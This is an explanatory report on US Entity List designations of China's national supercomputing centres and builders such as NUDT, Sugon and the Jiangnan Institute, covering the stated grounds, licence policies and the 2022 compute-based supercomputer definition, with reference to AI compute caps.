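# US Entity Listings of Chinese Supercomputing Centres and Their Military Ties

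## What are China's national supercomputing centres, and what is the US Entity List?

China's national supercomputing centres are state-backed sites that rent or grant time on a supercomputer to many outside users, including university laboratories and manufacturers. The Ministry of Science and Technology approved the first, in Tianjin, in May 2009. Xinhua's *Supercomputing centers unveil new engine for innovation in China* (2019) reports that centres in Shenzhen, Jinan, Changsha, Guangzhou and Wuxi followed within a decade. Zhengzhou came next. Between 2015 and 2021 the United States put all seven on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to send covered goods. It also listed a military university and several makers of the centres' machines and chips. In the 2021 round, the US Department of Commerce (2021) accused the newly listed bodies of involvement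 in "building supercomputers used by China's military actors", China's military modernisation or programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

The dispute matters outside trade law because it bears on any agreement to limit AI. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the AI chips or computing power that a state may make, hold or use. Scientists would want a scientific exemption, a clause that excludes machines declared to be for research. Each state would then have to decide whether to believe the other's declarations. The United States has already decided not to believe similar claims about Chinese supercomputers.

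### How fast is a supercomputer?

"Supercomputer" is a relative term. Li (2015), of the Chinese manufacturer Sugon, defined it in *中国超算产业的发展现状与展望* as the fastest class of large computer of the current era. US export rules, however, have used a fixed legal definition since 2022. A supercomputer consists of thousands of servers, called nodes, connected by a network fast enough for one program to run across all of them at once. Engineers measure its speed in arithmetic operations per second. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop is 10^18.

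A supercomputer's peak speed is its number of processor cores multiplied by its clock rate and by the number of operations each core can complete per clock tick. LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that now leads the world ranking, has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion ticks a second, so its stated peak of 2.736 exaflops implies 128 operations per core per tick. No real program keeps every core that busy, so the ranking instead uses the speed measured while the machine solves a very large system of linear equations, a test called High Performance Linpack.

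The gap between peak and measured speed can be large enough to reverse the order of two machines. TOP500 (2026), which publishes the twice-yearly ranking, reported in June that LineShine measured 2.198 exaflops, about 80 percent of its peak. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has a higher peak of 2.821 exaflops, but TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists its measured speed as 1.809 exaflops. Linpack, the test used for these measurements, also gives flattering results. On HPCG, a benchmark built around the irregular data access of real scientific programs, LineShine ranks first in the world with 22 petaflops, which is one percent of its Linpack score.

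Double precision means arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant decimal digits. Most physical simulations need this precision because they repeat calculations over many small time steps, as when modelling a shock wave or an ocean current, and rounding errors accumulate. Most AI training doesn't need it and uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and AI chips devote most of their circuitry to doing that arithmetic quickly.

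Linpack measures double-precision performance. On a companion test that allows mixed precision, TOP500 ranked LineShine fourth, at 7.92 exaflops, against 16.7 for El Capitan. LineShine uses only general-purpose processors, with no dedicated low-precision accelerators. So which of the two machines ranks higher depends on whether a compute cap is written in double-precision or low-precision exaflops. Experts cited by The Express Tribune (2026) thought LineShine's Linpack win might reveal more about Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than about its standing in AI.

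Owners also submit results to the ranking voluntarily, and LineShine had never appeared on the list before it took first place. The November 2026 list held 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), and TOP500 (2026) noted that nobody had reported another big system from China. Because owners can choose not to submit, the Chinese figure is best read as a minimum.

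### How outside users get time

Shared supercomputing centres work much the same way everywhere. A research group or company applies for an account and describes its project. The centre either grants computing time, usually after some scientific review, or sells it, measured in node-hours or core-hours. The user then logs in remotely, uploads a program and its data, and submits a job, which is a request for a certain number of nodes for a certain number of hours. Scheduling software queues the job, runs it when enough nodes are free, and deducts the time from the user's balance.

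Hundreds of unrelated jobs can run on the same supercomputer in a day. The centre's logs record which account ran each job, on how many nodes and for how long. The logs alone don't show what the program was computing, so the operator relies mostly on the project description unless somebody inspects the code or the data.

Officials describe the work at these sites in civilian terms. Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026) lists LineShine's fields as climate and ocean science, energy and materials, biomedicine, industrial simulation and artificial intelligence. There is no particular reason to doubt that most users work in these fields, but the American complaint is about the other users.

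### Three builders

Three organisations were leading China's push towards exascale machines in 2019, according to *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, builds the Tianhe supercomputers. The early ones ran largely on American parts. *2018 年中国高性能计算机性能 TOP100 排行榜* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2018), a ranking of China's hundred fastest computers, lists Tianhe-1A with 14,336 Intel and 7,168 Nvidia processors. The upgraded Tianhe-2A still had Intel processors but paired them with a Chinese accelerator, the Matrix-2000. Its measured speed was 61.4 petaflops, against a theoretical peak of 100.7. Phytium,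 a Tianjin chip company that the United States added to the Entity List in 2021, also drew on NUDT's processor designs.

The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi is the organisation behind Sunway, a line of Chinese processors and supercomputers. BIS said a research institute of the People's Liberation Army's General Staff owned it. The best-known Sunway machine is TaihuLight, installed in 2016, with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors of 260 cores each. Its measured performance was 93 petaflops, against a peak of 125.4. Sun and colleagues credit the machine to the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, so a foreign supplier checking the ranking would not have seen the Jiangnan Institute's name beside it.

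Sugon, formerly Dawning, is a commercial manufacturer in Beijing. In 2019 it owned a majority of Higon, which held stakes in two chip companies in Chengdu. One of them, Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, known as Hygon, designs x86 server processors, the same family as Intel's and AMD's chips. Software written for American servers can therefore run on Hygon chips with little change.

### The centres

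The table gives each centre's best-known machine and the year in which the United States listed the centre.

| City | Main machine | Builder | Host or founding body | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | Tianhe-1A | NUDT | Binhai New Area government, with NUDT | 2015 |
| Changsha | A smaller Tianhe-1A | NUDT | Hunan University | 2015 |
| Guangzhou | Tianhe-2, later Tianhe-2A | NUDT | Sun Yat-sen University, NUDT, province and city | 2015 |
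| Shenzhen | LineShine | Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center | Shenzhen city government | 2021 |
| Jinan | Sunway BlueLight | Sunway line | Shandong Computing Center | 2021 |
| Wuxi | Sunway TaihuLight | Sunway line | Tsinghua University | 2021 |
| Zhengzhou | Songshan | Sugon | Zhengzhou University | 2021 |
| Chengdu | Sugon system | Sugon | Chengdu city government | Not in the 2015 or 2021 rules |

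The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List; and Removal of Person* (2015) added the first three centres, together with NUDT. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added the next four. The bureau left Chengdu out both times, although its builder, Sugon, had been on the list since 2019. A listing applies to a named organisation, so a centre can house a listed company's machine without being listed itself.

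The host column shows how hard it is to sort these centres into civilian and military. Most hosts are ordinary universities or local governments. Zhengzhou University's *Zhengzhou National Super-computing Center officially approved by the Ministry of Science* (2021) describes a centre that the university mainly built. Dou (2019), in *Zhengzhou to Build China's Seventh Supercomputer Hub*, reported that it had a planned peak of 100 petaflops and was meant to support industry in a farming province. The Jinan centre is also a provincial computing centre, and a Shandong register of pilot data centres, *山东省省级新型数据中心（第一批）试点建设名单*, lists both names together. But Sun Yat-sen University's *The National Supercomputing Center* names NUDT as a co-founder of the Guangzhou centre, alongside the provincial and city governments and the civilian university that houses the site.

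The Shenzhen centre is also unusual because it is credited with building its own machine. TOP500 credits LineShine to the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, which Lockwood identifies as another English name for the Shenzhen national centre, and does not credit any of the three established builders. LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, is a professor at Sun Yat-sen University and directs the Shenzhen and Guangzhou centres, both of which are on the Entity List.

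### How an organisation gets onto the Entity List

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the Entity List in February 1997 to tell exporters which foreign bodies might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) explain that the grounds for listing have since widened to anything contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

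The End-User Review Committee decides which organisations go on the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and its other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member can propose a name, and the committee normally votes within 30 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add an entry but a unanimous vote to remove or change one. A department that loses a vote can appeal to two higher interagency boards and finally to the President, so one objecting department can make a removal slow and politically difficult but can't block it forever if other departments are willing to appeal.

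The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has been involved in harmful activities, is involved in them, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This wording comes from *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, the governing section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The standard is much lower than proof. The organisation need not have broken any US rule or even handled American goods. The risk may also arise from circumstances outside its control, for instance when its government keeps American officials from checking how a buyer uses exported equipment.

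The public sees little of the evidence behind a listing. BIS publishes a short statement of reasons with each one, and those for the supercomputing centres run to a few sentences. BIS wrote in its 2015 rule, when explaining an unrelated removal, that the committee weighs classified and law-enforcement information that the agency cannot release. BIS also gives no warning. The 2015 additions took effect on the day of publication, with no public comment beforehand, because BIS reasoned that advance notice would let the targets stockpile goods or set up new names and addresses.

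A listed organisation can ask in writing for removal and submit supporting documents. Its listing stays in force while the committee considers the request, and the committee's decision is final within the agency.

### What a listing does

Each entry specifies which items need a licence. For all seven centres and the three builders, every item "subject to the EAR" needs one. This covers American goods, software and technology, as well as some goods made abroad, a category that the United States enlarged in 2022. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List*, even ordinary American screws need a licence if they are bound for the Wuxi centre, though an exporter could otherwise ship them to China freely. The requirement applies whether the listed body is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the final user, and the usual licence exceptions are not available.

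Each entry also specifies how officials review licence applications. In 2015 BIS chose case-by-case review for NUDT and the first three centres. For the organisations it added in 2019 and 2021, it chose a presumption of denial, which means it refuses applications unless there is a strong reason to grant them. By the 2019 revision, NUDT was also subject to this presumption.

A listing restricts what can be sent to the listed body, so it is narrower than "blacklist" or "sanction", as people often call it, would suggest. An American company may still buy from a listed Chinese organisation, and a bank may generally transfer money to one if the payment isn't connected to an unlawful export. University scientists may collaborate with a listed university on fundamental research, meaning work whose results they are free to publish, provided it involves no transfer of controlled goods, software or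 data. BIS treats all such dealings as warning signs that call for extra checks.

Financial sanctions go much further. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, freezes the assets of the people and companies on its own list and generally forbids Americans to deal with them at all, according to OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*. BIS keeps a separate Denied Persons List for parties that have lost all export privileges.

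A listing also covers an organisation's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries or sister companies, unless they are acting as a front. This is presumably why BIS named Higon and the two Chengdu chip companies individually in 2019 instead of relying on Sugon's entry. In September 2025, BIS tried to close this gap with a rule extending restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, put the number of additional companies in China alone at around 20,000.

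The rule had barely taken effect when Washington suspended it for a year, following a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi that October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS had also stopped adding names to the list. Koren and Spicher counted no additions between October 2025 and late June 2026, compared with an average of one round every 35 days from 2018 to 2024. They point out that procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that isn't updated covers fewer of the relevant buyers over time.

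## Why did the United States list them in 2015, 2019 and 2021?

The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations put supercomputing bodies on the Entity List in February 2015, June 2019 and April 2021 respectively. BIS named sixteen bodies in all and published a few sentences of reasons each time. The US government has put little else on record about its case, so the exact wording matters. The reasons became less specific, from a stated belief about two particular machines in 2015 to one general sentence covering seven organisations in 2021.

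### The refused Intel chips

The first American action, before any listing, concerned a single sale of Intel processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2. This NUDT machine in Guangzhou already ran on Intel processors and had led the world ranking since 2013. The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015) gives its peak speed as 54 petaflops. The upgrade, planned for 2015, would have used more of the same Intel parts to double that to about 110 petaflops, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel with a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. Intel told the US authorities about its part in the upgrade, and they told it to apply for an export licence, according to MyJoyOnline's *Intel hit by supercomputer chip ban*.

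In August 2014, the Commerce Department formally notified Intel that it needed a licence to supply Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators for certain projects of Inspur, a Chinese computer maker that had helped to build Tianhe-2. Intel spokesman Chuck Mulloy told the *Wall Street Journal* that Intel dealt with Inspur and not with the centres themselves (Clark, 2015, *U.S. Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China*). Intel applied for the licence, but the department refused it. China Economic Review's *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects* dates the refusal to late autumn 2014.

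Intel had already lost the sale when BIS listed NUDT and the first three centres on 18 February 2015. BIS can require a licence for a single transaction by writing to the exporter, and US law keeps licence applications confidential, so neither the letter to Intel nor the licence refusal had to become public. The listing publicly extended the licence requirement from two lines of Intel chips to every product from every supplier.

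It remains unclear exactly what the August letter covered. San Jose Mercury News' *Feds block Intel chips for China supercomputer* reported that it concerned Tianhe-2, while Intel's own statement mentioned only projects with Inspur. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* noted that BIS did not list Inspur in 2015. American companies could therefore keep selling to Inspur, provided the goods weren't bound for one of the four listed bodies.

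Hardly anybody noticed the listing for seven weeks. Daily Sun's *Experts blast U.S. for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China* remarked on this in April, when the story broke and Intel confirmed that its application had been refused. Some of the coverage then confused the listing with the refusal. MyJoyOnline, for instance, reported that the Commerce Department's notice recorded the refusal, but BIS did not mention Intel in the rule.

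### 2015: a belief about two machines

In *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its grounds in two sentences. The first stated that NUDT had used American processors and boards to produce Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which stood at the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. Most of that was already in the published rankings. The second made the accusation that the two machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

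The export regulations' definition of nuclear explosive activities includes research on a nuclear device and its design, testing and maintenance. Simulating how a warhead ages could qualify, even if nobody built or detonated a device.

BIS did not say who held the belief or how firmly, who ran the jobs, how much of the machines' time they took, or which cities the allegation covered. Changsha had only the smaller Tianhe-1A, so its statement would still be true if the nuclear work ran only in Guangzhou and Tianjin.

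Of the four bodies, BIS attributed an action only to NUDT. The grounds for the listing mention the centres as the places that housed the machines. The review committee nevertheless determined that all four "have been involved" in activities contrary to US interests, and gave all four the same entry.

The committee also chose case-by-case review for all four. The same rule added seven people and businesses in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates for supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group that the United States classes as terrorist. The committee chose a stricter policy for those seven, a presumption of denial. BIS didn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a computing centre with many civilian users buys many harmless items, so officials wanted room to approve some sales.

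Readers at the time could easily have missed this. Clark reported that licences for the four would be "usually subject to a policy of denial", but the rule uses that phrase in a standard paragraph about the Entity List in general. The mistake may not have mattered much in practice, since the department had just refused the only publicly known application.

### 2019: owners and customers

In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security added Sugon, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and three companies in the Hygon group to the Entity List. It relied less on belief than it had in 2015 and more on facts that an outsider could at least try to check.

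BIS wrote that Sugon had "publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses and end users" of its computers. Sugon's own admission would be better evidence than an anonymous belief, but BIS did not quote or date any of the company's statements. The claim also concerns Sugon as a supplier, so it doesn't show that any military institute ran jobs at a shared national centre rather than on a Sugon computer it had bought.

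BIS gave an even simpler reason for listing the Jiangnan Institute, writing that it had a military owner and a mission to support military modernisation. If the ownership claim is right, the institute is a military body that designs computers, and the remaining question is who else uses them.

The committee based its decision on the chain of ownership from Sugon through Higon to the two Chengdu chip companies. It concluded that the three Hygon companies posed "a significant risk of being or becoming involved" in harmful activities. BIS did not allege that the companies themselves had done anything. The legal standard allows a listing on risk alone, and this is the clearest use of it in the three rules.

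In 2019, BIS also restated its 2015 grounds in slightly different words, writing that NUDT's machines were believed to support "nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities". This wording narrows the nuclear allegation to simulation, but it adds military simulation, which could mean anything from aircraft design to war games and was not among the 2015 grounds. BIS presented this as its original reason for the listing, so anyone who quotes the 2015 allegation from the 2019 rule will overstate its range.

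The most concrete allegation in the three rules is that, since 2015, NUDT had bought items under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that weren't on the list. BIS, which made the allegation, added the name and addresses to NUDT's entry. A Chinese reader could easily recognise the alias, since "Guofang Keji" means "national defence science and technology" and comes from the university's own Chinese name, but a foreign supplier checking the English name against the list could have missed it. By October 2022 the entry had grown to three aliases and eight addresses.

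The timing of the 2019 listings attracted as much comment as the grounds for them. BIS announced them a week before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet at the G20 summit in Osaka, and *US blocks more Chinese tech firms on national security concerns* (2019) predicted that they would raise tensions there. *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, described the move as new leverage for the talks.

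### 2021: seven bodies, one sentence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added seven more organisations to the Entity List, effective 8 April 2021. Four were the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The other three were the chip designers Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. The last two are linked by name to the Sunway line, since BIS recorded "Shenwei", the Chinese form of Sunway, as an alias for both.

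In its 2021 rule, BIS gave the same reason for listing all seven bodies. It wrote that they had procured American goods for activities that support China's "military actors, its destabilizing military modernization efforts, and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. BIS did not specify which of these three categories applied to which body. Its statement would be true of the Zhengzhou centre whether the centre had helped a military hospital with its data or run warhead simulations. The rule therefore does not establish that any particular one of these centres does nuclear work.

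The rule, which is the binding text, refers only to activities that "support" the military. Most people saw a different charge, "building supercomputers" that the military uses, because reporters worked from the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021). Shepardson's Reuters report, *U.S. adds Chinese supercomputing entities to economic blacklist* (2021), quoted this wording, as did the defence publisher Janes. This charge is more vivid and fits the chip designers well enough, but it fits the centres less well because most of them host and run machines that somebody else built.

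The press release also mentions hypersonic weapons, which do not appear in the grounds of any of the three rules. In it, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said that supercomputing was "vital for the development of many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons", and gave nuclear and hypersonic weapons as examples. Her claim is about supercomputing in general, so if it is right, it is a reason to worry about any large Chinese supercomputer, whoever runs it. It adds no evidence against Jinan or Wuxi in particular.

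### How the licence policy tightened

The committee did not apply a policy of case-by-case review to any supercomputing body it added after 2015, and it eventually withdrew that policy from the four bodies that had it.

| Listed bodies | February 2015 | June 2019 | April 2021 | From 21 October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDT | Case by case | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
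| Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin centres | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case | Presumption of denial |
| Sugon, Jiangnan Institute, three Hygon companies | Not listed | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou centres, three chip designers | Not listed | Not listed | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

In the explanatory part of its 2019 rule, BIS described the revision to NUDT's entry as the addition of one alias and four locations. The revision also made the licence policy stricter, but this appears only in the legal table at the end of the rule.

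The three original centres kept the milder policy for more than seven years. The University of Georgia's *Foreign Universities*, a compliance page that reproduces Entity List entries, still lists Guangzhou under case-by-case review alongside entries from December 2021. BIS had alleged that Guangzhou's machine was used for nuclear weapons work, yet an exporter had a better chance of a licence for Guangzhou than for Jinan, about which BIS had made only the general 2021 allegation. This suggests that the licence policy depended more on the mood in the year BIS wrote the entry than on the gravity of the charge.

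The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) revised 28 Chinese entries, including all sixteen from the three earlier rules, and moved Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to a presumption of denial from 21 October 2022. It also added a footnote to each entry, extending the controls to more foreign-made goods. Sugon's entry in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, was still in that form in July 2026.

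BIS has since applied a stricter policy to some newly listed entities. In March 2025 it listed Suma Technology, a company in Kunshan, under a "policy of denial" rather than a "presumption of denial".

### The unpublished evidence

BIS published no evidence with any of the three rules. In April 2015, journalists at The Register asked the review committee why it had listed the four bodies and got no answer. Nobody outside the government can check the nuclear allegation against the material officials based it on.

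The official defence for not publishing the evidence is that the committee's sources must stay secret. In 2015 BIS gave this reason only for a removal from the list, but it clearly applies to the Chinese additions too. If American agencies learned about jobs on Tianhe-2 from an informant or an intercepted message, they would lose that source by publishing the proof.

Secrecy is a better reason for the government to withhold its sources than to withhold its allegations. In 2015 BIS named two machines and the kind of work it suspected, and in 2019 it gave individual reasons for listing Sugon and the Jiangnan Institute. It also gave a reason in September 2025, when its rule listing the National Time Service Center of the Chinese Academy of Sciences referred to military space activities and quantum technology (Federal Register, 2025). That explanation is brief, but readers can learn from it what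 the complaint is. BIS gave no comparable explanation for the seven bodies it listed in 2021.

Officials may have grouped the seven together to protect sources. If only a dozen people know that a weapons institute uses the Wuxi machine, even saying so could expose one of them. Officials may also have had strong evidence on some of the seven and thin evidence on others, and the published sentence is equally consistent with both explanations.

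### No hearing beforehand

None of the sixteen bodies had a chance to respond before its listing took effect. In 2015 BIS justified this by citing the risk of stockpiling and an exception for military and foreign affairs in the law on federal rulemaking. Congress then exempted such rules from public notice and comment in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so in its 2019 and 2021 rules BIS only cited that exemption.

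The argument that advance warning would allow stockpiling is sound in general but somewhat weak for Tianhe-2. Intel had known since August 2014 that it needed a licence, and its customer must have noticed when the chips failed to arrive. A warning could still have led the customer to stockpile other goods from companies that, unlike Intel, had received no letter.

The removal in the 2015 rule shows how listing a company without a hearing can harm an innocent business. In December 2013, BIS listed SATCO GmbH, of Bremen, as part of a ring that procured American goods illegally. An unrelated company with the same name asked for the entry to be removed because it was suffering the consequences. BIS found that no SATCO GmbH legally existed in Bremen and had no sign that the ring had used the name since the listing, so it deleted the entry after fourteen months. A Chinese state computing centre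 would find it harder to get removed, because it would have to prove that none of its many users does military work.

BIS answers complaints about fairness by saying that a listing is a preventive measure, not a conviction. In each rule, it justified the additions by the value of reviewing exports before they leave. In 2015 the aim was to prevent violations of the export regulations. In 2019 it was to prevent activities contrary to US national security and foreign policy, whether or not they broke the regulations, and in 2021 BIS cited both aims.

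It seems right that a government does not owe foreign buyers its technology, and that declining to sell needs less proof than punishing someone. But the term "prior review" fits the 2015 policy, under which officials were supposed to consider each application on its merits, much better than it fits a presumption of denial, under which the outcome is nearly settled before the application arrives.

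### Denials and the charge of protectionism

The listed bodies said little in public. When the 2015 listing came to light, three of the centres, Inspur and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not immediately respond to Clark. The Guangzhou centre declined to comment, and an employee there told CIO's reporter, "We are not very clear on this situation." Tianhe-2's designers had earlier described its work as mostly scientific, with genome research as an example. That description is compatible with the American allegation, because a machine used mostly for science could also be used for work on warheads.

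Beijing responded more loudly, and mainly criticised American motives. After the 2019 listing, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lu Kang said that China strongly opposed the crackdown. In April 2021 his fellow spokesman Zhao Lijian accused Washington of abusing the concept of national security to suppress Chinese technology companies and keep its monopoly, according to China Daily's *China to take necessary actions against US sanctions* (2021). *End to US mistreatment of Chinese firms urged*, also in China Daily, included the accusation of a "technological blockade" and the boast that Chinese supercomputers still led the world. According to CGTN's *China will take necessary measures to uphold rights of Chinese companies* (2021), Zhao added that American pressure would only strengthen China's resolve to innovate for itself, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) complained of havoc in the international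 trading order. MOFCOM was still objecting to "overstretching the concept of national security" when BIS added other Chinese bodies in September 2025.

The charge of protectionism is not really fair, in the ordinary sense of shielding home producers from foreign competitors. In 2015 the American producer was Intel, and it lost the sale. According to TOP500's article, Intel had discounted the original Tianhe-2 chips by nearly 70 percent to gain its foothold in China, so the refusal also wasted that investment.

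The more serious version of the charge is that Washington wanted to hold back a rival that had taken first place. Daily Sun's experts suspected this in 2015. They could point out that Intel had just agreed to supply a 180-petaflop machine, Aurora, to the US Department of Energy. The 2019 rule also gives this version some support, since BIS mentioned the three builders' lead in exascale computing before mentioning their military ties.

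The US government published the 2015 listing in the Federal Register, where it went unnoticed for seven weeks, so it was probably not intended as a bargaining chip or a public humiliation. The policy also survived two changes of party in the White House, which makes it unlikely that it was leverage for one summit. The two motives are also hard to separate if, as Raimondo argued, supercomputing serves almost all modern weapons. Slowing Chinese supercomputing is then itself a security aim, which officials could sincerely hold without any evidence about a particular centre.

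Some American critics accepted the security aim and did not dispute what the machines were used for, but doubted the method. Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Clark that the restrictions would push China to develop its own technology and make American suppliers look unreliable. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, had just published a similar argument about older limits on fast chips. He recalled opposing those limits while running the agency, because the health of the American computer industry mattered more to the agency than a lead over any one country.

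### What a reader can infer from a listing

A listing shows that most of the voting departments on the committee accepted the case against the listed organisation. That deserves some weight, particularly for the nuclear allegation, because the Department of Energy has a seat. The department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and knows what simulating weapons on a large computer involves. But outsiders don't know how the department voted or how much evidence the decision rested on.

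The 2015 rule therefore supports only the conclusion that, in February 2015, US agencies believed somebody was using Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 for work on nuclear weapons. It doesn't show how much of the computers' work this was or whether the centres' managers knew of it. The rule is also dated. Tianhe-1A dates from 2010, and a listing stays in force until the committee votes to change it, so nobody has to show that the original reason still holds.

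The absence of a listing proves even less. Inspur helped to build Tianhe-2 but was not on the 2015 list, and BIS did not list the Chengdu centre in 2021 even though the centre houses a machine from a listed company.

The list is also hard to use for telling one centre from another. A listing is informative to the extent that officials list centres with military users and leave out purely civilian ones. By April 2021 they had listed all seven centres that China founded in its first decade of building them. Either all seven served the military in some way that officials could specify, or the committee had come to see any national supercomputing centre as inherently a risk. The published grounds for the last four fit both explanations, so a reader who wants to know whether Zhengzhou resembles Guangzhou has to look at contracts, research papers and user lists.

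## What did the 2022 supercomputer rules add?

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued a rule that requires exporters to get a licence to supply chips or computers for any machine in China above a certain speed, regardless of who owns it or what it is used for. Under this rule, it hardly matters whether the Zhengzhou centre resembles the one in Guangzhou. The rule also extended US licensing to many supercomputer parts made in other countries.

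### Why a list of names was not enough

A listing covers goods "subject to the EAR", which before 2022 mostly meant American goods and foreign goods with enough American content. BIS explained that factories outside the United States make many supercomputer parts based on American technology and software. Suppose Phytium, the Tianjin chip company listed in 2021, designed a processor and ordered it from a factory in Taiwan. Even if the factory depended on American design software and machines, the finished chip could go to Tianjin without falling under American export law.

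It was also hard to know who would use a machine. The United States already controlled exports for nuclear and missile work, but those controls generally apply only if the seller knows about the forbidden use. A company that sells processors to a shared computing centre rarely knows whose jobs will run on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in 2022 that such controls were weakened by military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology and facilities between civilian and military bodies. It later added that officials and exporters found it much harder to identify sales that were "only for civil end uses" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

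The 2022 control depends instead on facts a seller might be able to find out: how fast the supercomputer is, how much space it takes up and where it is located.

BIS also described the harm more fully than it had in any of the three listings. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to analyse battlefield effects and to speed up military planning. It presented this as fact rather than as a belief, as it had in 2015. In support, it cited an intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The assessment is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show what any particular computer was running.

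### The definition in numbers

BIS defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak speed of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or at least 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit arithmetic), within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less.

Two older Chinese machines, Tianhe-2A and Sunway TaihuLight, meet the 100-petaflop double-precision threshold only because the rule uses peak speed. Their peaks are 100.7 and 125.4 petaflops, but their measured Linpack speeds fall below the threshold. Peak speed is also a more practical test for exporters, who can calculate it from a parts list before the machine is running.

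The threshold doesn't mark the speed at which a computer becomes useful for weapons work. Tianhe-2, one of the two machines in the 2015 nuclear allegation, had a peak speed of 54 petaflops, about half the later threshold. BIS may have set the figure just low enough to include Tianhe-2A.

A commenter objecting to the 2022 rule cited research that Chinese military systems mostly use older, Chinese-made chips, which American controls barely affect. BIS replied that this may be true of some weapons but that advanced chips are critical for the supercomputers on which China designs its most advanced weapons. If the 2015 allegation was right, though, some nuclear work was already running on processors from 2013 or earlier. Newer chips would help designers run larger or more detailed simulations, but a state without them could still do some of this work.

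An operator needs 5,129 Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model, to reach the double-precision threshold for a supercomputer, which is 100 petaflops (100,000 teraflops). Nvidia's datasheet lists the A100's top double-precision speed as 19.5 teraflops, and 100,000 divided by 19.5 is 5,128.2. The table repeats the calculation for two later Nvidia chips, also using datasheet figures.

| Chip | Double precision, teraflops | Chips for 100 petaflops | Single precision, teraflops | Chips for 200 petaflops |
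|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 5,129 | 19.5 | 10,257 |
| H200 (2024) | 67 | 1,493 | 67 | 2,986 |
| B300 (2025) | 1.25 | 80,000 | 75 | 2,667 |

The double-precision speeds of the A100 and H200 come from their matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The A100's ordinary circuits reach only 9.7 teraflops, and at that speed the count would be 10,310 chips. BIS's definition refers to "maximum" theoretical capacity, so the higher speed probably applies.

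Nvidia's B300 chip shows why the definition needs the single-precision test. Nvidia removed most of the chip's double-precision capacity to make room for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. With a double-precision test alone, a Chinese operator could build an enormous AI cluster of 79,999 B300s that would not legally count as a supercomputer. A cluster of only 2,667 B300s meets the single-precision test.

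Most AI training uses arithmetic on 16 or fewer bits, which neither test measures. The definition covers AI clusters only because current AI chips are still fast at 32-bit arithmetic.

### What the volume limit does

The limit of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) is equivalent to 6,400 square feet of floor filled to 6.5 feet, the height of a typical server rack. Without such a limit, a telecoms company's ordinary servers, spread over a whole campus, might together reach 100 petaflops and count as a supercomputer.

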